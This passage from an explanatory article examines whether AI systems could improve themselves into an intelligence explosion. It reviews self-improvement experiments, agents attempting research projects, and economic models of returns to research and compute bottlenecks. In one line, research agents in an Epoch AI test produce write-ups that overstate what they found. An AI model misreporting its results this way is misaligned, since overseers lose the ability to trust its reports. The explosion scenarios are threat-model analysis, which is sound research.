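The advantage also shrank when both systems could keep changing their improvers. After 200 rounds on the mathematics task, the agents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. On Polyglot, the version with an editable improver did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Learning to keep notes may help an improver mainly at the start.

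The improvements these systems found through this limited self-modification often carried over to new tasks and new models. None of the systems showed progress that kept accelerating, but this is only weak evidence against self-amplification in general, because the runs lasted days or weeks and a fixed language model limits how good the improver can become.

### Improving how models are trained

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for better algorithms and code. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the search builds on the better ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics and computing among examples of systems improving results on automatically scored tasks.

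The search does not retrain the models that propose the changes. For a better training algorithm to affect the proposals, engineers would have to use it to train a new model and then put that model into the search. Even then, the proposals might be no better. If an algorithm cuts the cost of training by 10%, a company can train the same model for less money, but that model will propose ideas of the same quality. To get better proposals, the company would have to spend the saving on a larger model or more experiments.

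Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, tried a simpler loop in 2026. He gave a coding agent the program that trains a small language model. The agent could change the program, train the model for a few minutes and use the result to plan its next experiment. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days. The small model could not have done the agent's job, so improving the model did not make the agent better at improving models.

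The AI company Prime Intellect compared 18 models on a similar problem in 153 runs without human help. The task came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. People had cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,600, about a fifth. Prime Intellect measured how much of that reduction the AI models could achieve without internet access.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined techniques similar to those in published research. But Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how well they interpreted noisy results. An improver needs these skills, so newer models can clearly be better improvers. The speedrun did not make these two models better, because Anthropic had finished training both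 before it began.

AI companies also use their models for this kind of work. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's 81-page system card, a technical and safety report, does not mention this help, so it is hard to know how much of the work Sol did. Training Luna did not improve Sol, though researchers could have spent the time they saved on Sol's successor.

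### Attempting whole research projects

In most of these experiments, people chose the problem and supplied a way to score the answer. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI set a harder task, testing whether AI agents can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents have not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The paper's method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

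GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. Both already knew the method from their training, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

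Fable 5's 2% on Epoch AI's test is striking because it was among the best models at the speedrun. The speedrun rewarded carefully combining known techniques, while Epoch AI's test required a new one. A self-improving system could be very good at combining known techniques and still depend on people to invent new ones. How much this would slow AI development depends on how much of its progress comes from new methods rather than many small adjustments.

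Kirgis and colleagues set an even more open-ended task. They took the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on how to detect when the data a model receives have drifted from the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

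The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix only one bug for them. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' judgment was much worse. They began with ideas close to the human authors' but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

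The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Developers could use a reliable AI reviewer's verdicts to train better research agents, but Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the agents' own review process was reliable. It rejected every draft, but both papers were poor, so a process that rejected everything regardless of quality would have looked just as accurate.

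Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But the marks were so low that bias is unlikely to explain them fully. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made most of the same mistakes.

Both experiments tested whether an AI could take over the parts of the improver's job that people still do, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. The models in these experiments mostly could not. Neither experiment was a self-improvement loop, because nothing the agents discovered was used to improve them.

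That answer may not last. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities AI research needs were also getting harder to measure. One such difficulty already affects Epoch AI's test. Once people publish a new method, later models can learn about it in training, so researchers need another unpublished method to test them fairly. Kirgis and colleagues can repeat their test with new papers, but for each one they need researchers willing to share a question before publishing their own answer.

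## Returns to research: whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A self-improvement loop speeds up only if its gains outweigh the growing difficulty of research. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this balance as an equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling optimisation power doubles the rate of improvement if recalcitrance stays constant, but the rate doesn't change if recalcitrance doubles too. Once AI does the research, every improvement to the AI adds to optimisation power.

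Yudkowsky took up the same question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking how much thinking power an AI would gain by using what it already had to improve itself. He looked for evidence in chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. He also wanted people to write down the possible returns as formulas, so that they could use historical evidence to rule some out. Later researchers have mostly done this with a formula from economics.

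### Jones's law

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed a law for how technology grows:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is. In work on AI, A usually stands for software efficiency. If A doubles, a company can run an equally good AI on half the computing power.

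The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery or get in each other's way, so λ is at most 1. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

The other exponent, β (beta), accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see if we divide both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

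growth rate of A = δ L^λ ÷ A^β

This has the same form as Bostrom's equation, with research effort as the optimisation power and A^β as the recalcitrance. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29%. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a steady rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more research labour. Jones thought technology had kept growing steadily because it supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

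AI could supply them much faster. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual way of adding this to Jones's law. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. The amount of research labour is then L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with C × A gives:

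growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right is now fixed except A. The growth rate rises with every improvement if λ is larger than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ ÷ β is above 1. Researchers call this ratio the returns to research, or r.

In plainer terms, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 1.5, one doubling of effort leads to 1.5 doublings of efficiency and so to 1.5 doublings of AI labour, which is more than the loop started with. If r is 0.8, each round returns less than it used, and progress continues but slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.)

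An r above 1 could produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no growth in chips or human researchers.

### How much difference r makes

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and β is 0.5. Under Jones's law, each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long it takes to reach ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain.

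| λ | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 22 months | 167 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 months | 90 months |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 16 days | 40 months |

Gains of this size have happened before. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to match it about 700-fold, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years, during which people did most of the research and the number of researchers grew quickly.

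Crossing the threshold makes little difference by itself. Ten doublings take 124 months if λ is 0.49 and 116 months if it is 0.51. Progress accelerates only in the second case, and each doubling is 0.7% shorter than the last, which nobody would notice for years. Even an r of 1.2 saves only a quarter of the time compared with steady growth. Dramatic speedups come from values of r well above 1, or from a very large number of doublings.

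The starting speed can matter more than r. If the loop with an r of 0.8 took six months for its first doubling instead of 12, it would complete ten doublings in 84 months. It would finish before the loop with an r of 1.2, even though each of its doublings would take longer than the one before.

Two loops with the same r can also progress at different speeds. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is again 1.2, but ten doublings take 103 months instead of 90, because the time per doubling shrinks more slowly when the exponents are smaller.

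### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Then r equals the number of times efficiency doubles per year divided by the number of times research effort doubles per year.

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast AI software has become more efficient. The last column of the table shows what r would be if research effort had tripled every year. The tripling is a rough assumption, based on their figures that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

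| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining in general (2024 estimate) | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 2.1 |

With the same figure for research effort, r could be well below the threshold or about twice the threshold. The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages, but even the two that cover all stages differ by a factor of almost three.

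Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this test to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They relied heavily on estimates from Epoch AI and argued that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had fully automated AI research.

Later that year, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden explained in detail how they estimated r. They started with computer vision, the field of software that interprets images, because it had the best data. Each time the number of researchers in the field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. They then made five adjustments.

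| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other later stages improve too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger hardware, which makes new kinds of algorithm possible | 1.7 |
| Software would be closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

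They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with 1.2 as the middle value, and put the chance that r is above 1 at about 60%.

The largest adjustment is also one of the hardest to check. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can use the saving to train a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many doublings in the number of copies of the old model would be as useful as that improvement. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. They chose 2. Using 1.7 would have made the final r almost exactly 1, and leaving out the adjustment would have made it about 0.6.

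Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards) by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with very wide uncertainty.

They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power since late 2022, and their figures imply an r of about 0.96. Counting papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. The OpenAI measure also omits university research that the company used. If that outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI did, this measure overstates the growth in total effort, and the true r is higher.

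All these estimates describe a period when computing power was growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if it stopped growing, r could fall to a third of its estimated value, which would put all their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden lower their own estimate of r by only a quarter for the same reason.

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, use a range for r of 1.2 to 1.9 to estimate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays in that range and that nothing else slows research. The estimate also depends on the initial pace of progress. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, the pace only doubles over ten doublings of efficiency.

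The threshold of r = 1 applies when AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research labour. People still do part of the work, so a better model adds less, and an r above 1 would not mean that an explosion had already begun. Cunningham and colleagues therefore include two further quantities: how much an AI's capability rises with better algorithms, and how much research effort rises with capability.

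A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since companies began using coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point. They conclude that this feedback loop is not yet strong enough but has been getting stronger.

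### From thousands of researchers to millions

The data behind every estimate of r come from periods when people did most of the research. Jones designed his law for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI could do expert research at today's running costs, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. No field has gone through an increase that large, so nobody knows whether λ would stay the same.

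In Jones's law, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already. Phil Trammell considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next.

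Trammell adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools can raise this limit. An accurate simulation of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at the same time. In his model, there are three possible outcomes even if r is above 1:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual result holds and progress explodes.
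- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to allow steady percentage growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An r below 1 still rules out a software explosion in this model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

AIs doing research could be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and they can share code and results. This could greatly increase useful parallel work, though probably as a one-time gain. But copies of the same model may keep producing similar ideas, as Salvaggio warned. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers will eventually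 be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says today's are much less varied.

Trammell proposes measuring the effect by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training a small nanoGPT model more efficiently. If 1,000 agents make little more progress than 100, most of the extra agents are duplicating work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether the extra agents can contribute more. This would help separate λ from β, which historical growth rates cannot do.

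### How large an explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much progress an explosion would produce. They assumed that an AI company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast as a person. They kept computing power fixed and assumed that nobody paused the work to check its safety.

These AIs would supply 900 times as much research labour, but in one of the calculations progress is only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up 2.8-fold, and making each one 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold. The extra speed helps more because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone else's work. Surveys of AI researchers suggested that software progress would speed up 10-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of eight, within a range from two to 32, partly because earlier AI systems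 might already have found the easiest improvements.

This first jump accounts for much of the result. They assumed that software had recently been doubling in efficiency every three months, so an eightfold increase in speed would cut the first doubling to about 11 days. If r then stayed at 1.2, and duplicated effort had the effect they thought most likely, ten doublings would take a little over three months, or just under five months if r were 0.8. Without the jump, ten doublings at a steady pace would take two and a half years.

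Because each of these numbers is uncertain, Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different combinations. They concluded:

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

The years in the first column are years of overall AI progress at recent rates. About half of that progress came from using more computing power, which the simulations hold fixed. Software alone would therefore have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to produce three years of overall progress.

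Davidson and Houlden's forecast is slower than some earlier ones. Forethought notes that Bostrom considered a transition of days or weeks plausible, and that Yudkowsky predicted an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". Davidson and Houlden thought that making 30 years of progress in one year would require a completely new approach to AI.

The size of an explosion also depends on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden guessed that an AI able to automate AI research might take 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Software might close that gap and then improve much further, because human brains learn from limited data and have physical constraints that computers do not. In total, they allowed for a further six to 16 factors of ten. They called this guesswork, and noted that the largest gain in Epoch AI's data was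 100-fold over three years.

They assumed that r falls steadily as software approaches its limit and reaches zero there. With their central estimates, progress speeds up at first but starts to slow down once software is a few orders of magnitude more efficient. An r above 1 at the start may therefore produce a burst of progress rather than a lasting explosion.

Individual parts of AI software can reach their limits much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on AI chips, which can become only twice as efficient if it already uses half of a chip's capacity. Like an optimising compiler, an AI that improves such code could speed up progress for a while and then run out of improvements. A high r measured during that period would be a poor predictor of later progress.

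### More researchers or better ones

The substitution L = C × A treats a better AI as a larger number of equally good AIs. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and says economists have not yet modelled an intelligence explosion itself. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

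Efficiency gains help little if the AI is not good enough to begin with. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. They are less sure than Ord whether estimates of r are too high or too low. A more intelligent researcher might do the work of many ordinary ones, which would raise r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

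Karthik Tadepalli makes a similar objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In his model, efficiency determines how much work an AI can do on a fixed number of chips, and capability determines which research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

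He estimated r at 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate uses METR's measurements of the length, in human working time, of software or research tasks that AI completes half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months.

An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations, so the cost of running AI researchers was more often the obstacle than what they could do. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth had an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Measuring the growth rate of efficiency accurately would do more to settle whether an explosion would occur than measuring everything else in the model.

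The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they need for experiments. That additional need could make an explosion less likely than 49%.

An explosion in AI research might also leave other abilities behind, as Chalmers's argument allows. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms contribute to further improvement. If progress in other areas depends on scarce data, AI could improve at an accelerating rate at optimising AI, but much more slowly at medicine or management.

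### Feedback through the wider economy

Better AI can also help people design better chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, US National Bureau of Economic Research, April 2026) generalizes Jones's model to include these effects. In the generalized model, research in one part of the economy can make research in other parts more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

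An explosion could therefore happen even if r for software alone were below 1. Cunningham and colleagues give a version of the condition that adds the strengths of the loops. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade if it were the only loop. If AI's earnings also paid for more training and more experiments, and each of these added 0.2, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

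Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, with all software research and 5% of research in other sectors automated. Simulated output became infinite within six years. Real output can't become infinite, but the result means that growth would speed up sharply until something outside the model stopped it.

These wider loops would probably take longer than a software explosion. A company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately, while Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Davidson and colleagues found that tasks AI could not yet do would not prevent explosive growth if automation spread to them fast enough.

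## Limits from computing power and from tasks AI cannot do

Most estimates of r, the returns to research, treat labour as the only input to AI research. Research also needs chips to test ideas on, and it includes tasks that AI cannot yet do. If a company suddenly had millions of AI systems doing research, many of them might have to wait for an experiment to finish or for a person to complete one of those tasks.

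### Substitutes and complements

The dispute about self-improving AI is over whether research labor and the chips used for experiments are substitutes or complements. In a bakery, mixers and bakers are substitutes, because a bakery with too few mixers can hire more people to knead dough by hand. Nobody can bake a loaf by hand, though, so a bakery with one oven soon gains nothing from hiring another baker, which makes ovens and bakers complements.

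Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a business changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of mixers. If the bakery responds by using about 20% more mixers per baker, σ is 2, and if it uses only 5% more, σ is 0.5. A σ of 0 means the ratio never changes, as with vans that each need exactly one driver. Two inputs count as substitutes if σ is above 1 and as complements if it is below 1.

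The usual formula for combining them is:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is the computing power for experiments, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight given to computing power, between 0 and 1. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The remaining term depends only on K, so K sets a ceiling on F.

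The table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, with γ at 0.5.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No ceiling |

The highest result is only about twice the lowest with ten times the labour, but more than 130 times the lowest with 1,000 times the labour. The first gains from automating research are therefore weak evidence of where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

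### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. They assumed that AI could do everything a human researcher does and that the number of chips stayed the same. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in Jones's law. If σ is exactly 1 and computing power has half the weight, r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, new ideas would have to get easier to find as research advanced. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

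They then estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company-year, they compared the ratio of computing power to staff with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. If companies keep their costs down, σ is the slope of the line relating the two ratios on logarithmic scales.

This first specification gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, computing power and labour looked like strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

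The second specification measures experiments instead of raw computing power. As companies train larger models, they may need larger experiments to find out what works at that size. If a company's computing power and the size of its models both grow tenfold, it can run no more experiments near full size than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

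The same companies produced opposite answers because the price of a calculation and the price of a large experiment moved in different directions. Calculations became much cheaper compared with wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as a bakery does when it replaces kneaders with cheap mixers. But models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by experiments, the companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive, as a bakery would if the price of ovens rose and it couldn't do without them.

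The data are too weak to show which description is right. None of the companies published a full record of its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. In the second specification, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The fixed ratio also means that once the equation includes training compute, there is little left for it to explain except changes in staff numbers. The staff figures also include people who do no research.

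Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different subsets of the data. Using only data from DeepMind, which had the best wage records, they got 2.30 from the first specification and −0.01 from the second. Using only the years from 2020, they got 1.49 and −0.77. But when they calculated chip prices differently, the first specification gave 0.89, which is on the complements side of the threshold of 1, though only by about one standard error. They also point out that adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer if raw computing power were the right thing to measure, yet the answer changed completely. This is a reason to doubt the first specification, but it doesn't show that the second is correct.

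### Getting more out of the same chips

Economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital in other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If the same values applied to AI research, software progress would be limited to between two and 100 times its current speed, however many AI researchers there were. An estimate of 0.7 for American factories gives a limit of about six times. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a limit below ten times is implausible and that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

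One reason is that the industrial data come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. The data also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not the effect of having workers who think faster or better. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

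Better researchers could also save computing power by testing ideas on smaller models, designing experiments that answer several questions, and stopping a run as soon as the result is clear. Factories have few comparable savings because, for example, a washing-machine maker cannot learn much from building a miniature version.

Small experiments are useful only if their results hold for large models. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale. Researchers would learn little about such a benefit from a small experiment unless they could predict how it would grow with scale.

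Experiments also need less computation as software improves. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Both inputs then grow together, which raises the ceiling. Whitfill and Wu rule this out in their second specification by assuming that companies use every saving to train more capable models, so that experiments must use more computation too.

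Forethought replies that large experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade, because the biggest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If a shortage of large experiments seriously limited progress in algorithms, that progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against milder complementarity, because the number of researchers also grew quickly in those years and could have hidden some of the effect.

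The supply of chips is growing as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's computing power has increased significantly since 2025. The worldwide stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company whose research was limited entirely by chips could do 3.3 times as much research after a year, but only about 35% more after three months. Growing supply can keep progress from stalling, but it can add little to an intelligence explosion that is supposed to take months.

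Forethought expects a shortage of computing power to matter little at first but much more after several orders of magnitude of progress. It gives a 10–40% chance that, within a year and without new hardware, better software could have the same effect as 100,000 times as much training compute. OpenAI similarly says computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

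Even with enough computing power, AI could still have to wait for people to do the tasks it cannot. Tadepalli models research as many tasks that complement one another. AI can do a share α of them, and people must do the rest. The parameter σ measures how well work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another, and he sets it at 0.61.

However fast the AI works, people still have to finish their part. If L is the amount of human labour, total research capacity can never exceed:

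L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

With a σ of 0, this is Amdahl's law, the rule from computer design that meant Gwern's trading firm could at most double its speed while a person took up half the time. Tadepalli's σ gives a higher ceiling. If AI could do half the tasks, the ceiling would be about six times what the people could do alone, and if it could do 90% of them, about 370 times.

Greater capability raises that ceiling, but AI must also become more efficient to get near it. Without efficiency gains, a fixed number of AI workers would be spread over more and more tasks as capability grew. Efficiency gains alone would produce enormous amounts of work on the tasks AI can already do, while the people doing the other tasks fell further behind.

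Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI technology makes AI η% more efficient (η is the Greek letter eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). With λ for duplicated effort and β for the growing difficulty of research, as in Jones's law, an explosion requires both of these:

- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

For progress to accelerate, each doubling of total research effort must more than double both the AI labour available from the same chips and the ceiling set by tasks that only humans can do. The return to efficiency is the number of times that AI labour doubles for each doubling of research effort, and the return to capability is the same measure for the ceiling. Both must be above 1, and the lower of the two determines how fast progress accelerates.

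Tadepalli estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The logarithm of the first rate divided by the logarithm of the second is 1.07, so the condition holds only narrowly. The estimates he combines range from a 9% improvement in efficiency a year to a 3.2-fold improvement.

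The capability estimate of 3.45 starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then uses the time METR's tasks take people to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. This step is the most fragile because it assumes that real research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's test. He considers a range of 30% to 73% for the share automated by each doubling.

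Both conditions held in the 49% of simulations that led to an explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The 49% is the share of explosions among combinations of numbers that Tadepalli drew from ranges wide enough to cover the published evidence, and he says it is not a probability. In the typical simulation, the lower of the two returns was 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold. The typical capability return, 2.01, was also lower than his main estimate.

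The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck would be a further limit in addition to both conditions. In practice, AI researchers and their experiments would also have to share the same chips. However, the model treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. If such judgment turned out to be worth far more than a larger number of ordinary researchers, an explosion would be more likely than the simulations suggest.

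### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks these limits have a large combined effect. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that AI's self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He thinks even AI that did all the research itself would face diminishing returns.

Naam's calculation builds on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figures put the shortfall at less than a factor of two. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call their figures very loose and a first draft. They say the most uncertain number is how much a more capable AI speeds up progress in algorithms. They also consider whether shortages of data, training compute or experiments might keep an acceleration from lasting, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid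 acceleration.

Naam (2026) reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that researchers at OpenAI were using 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) but running only 1.6 times as many experiments each. One would expect this if experiments depended on something scarcer than AI labour.

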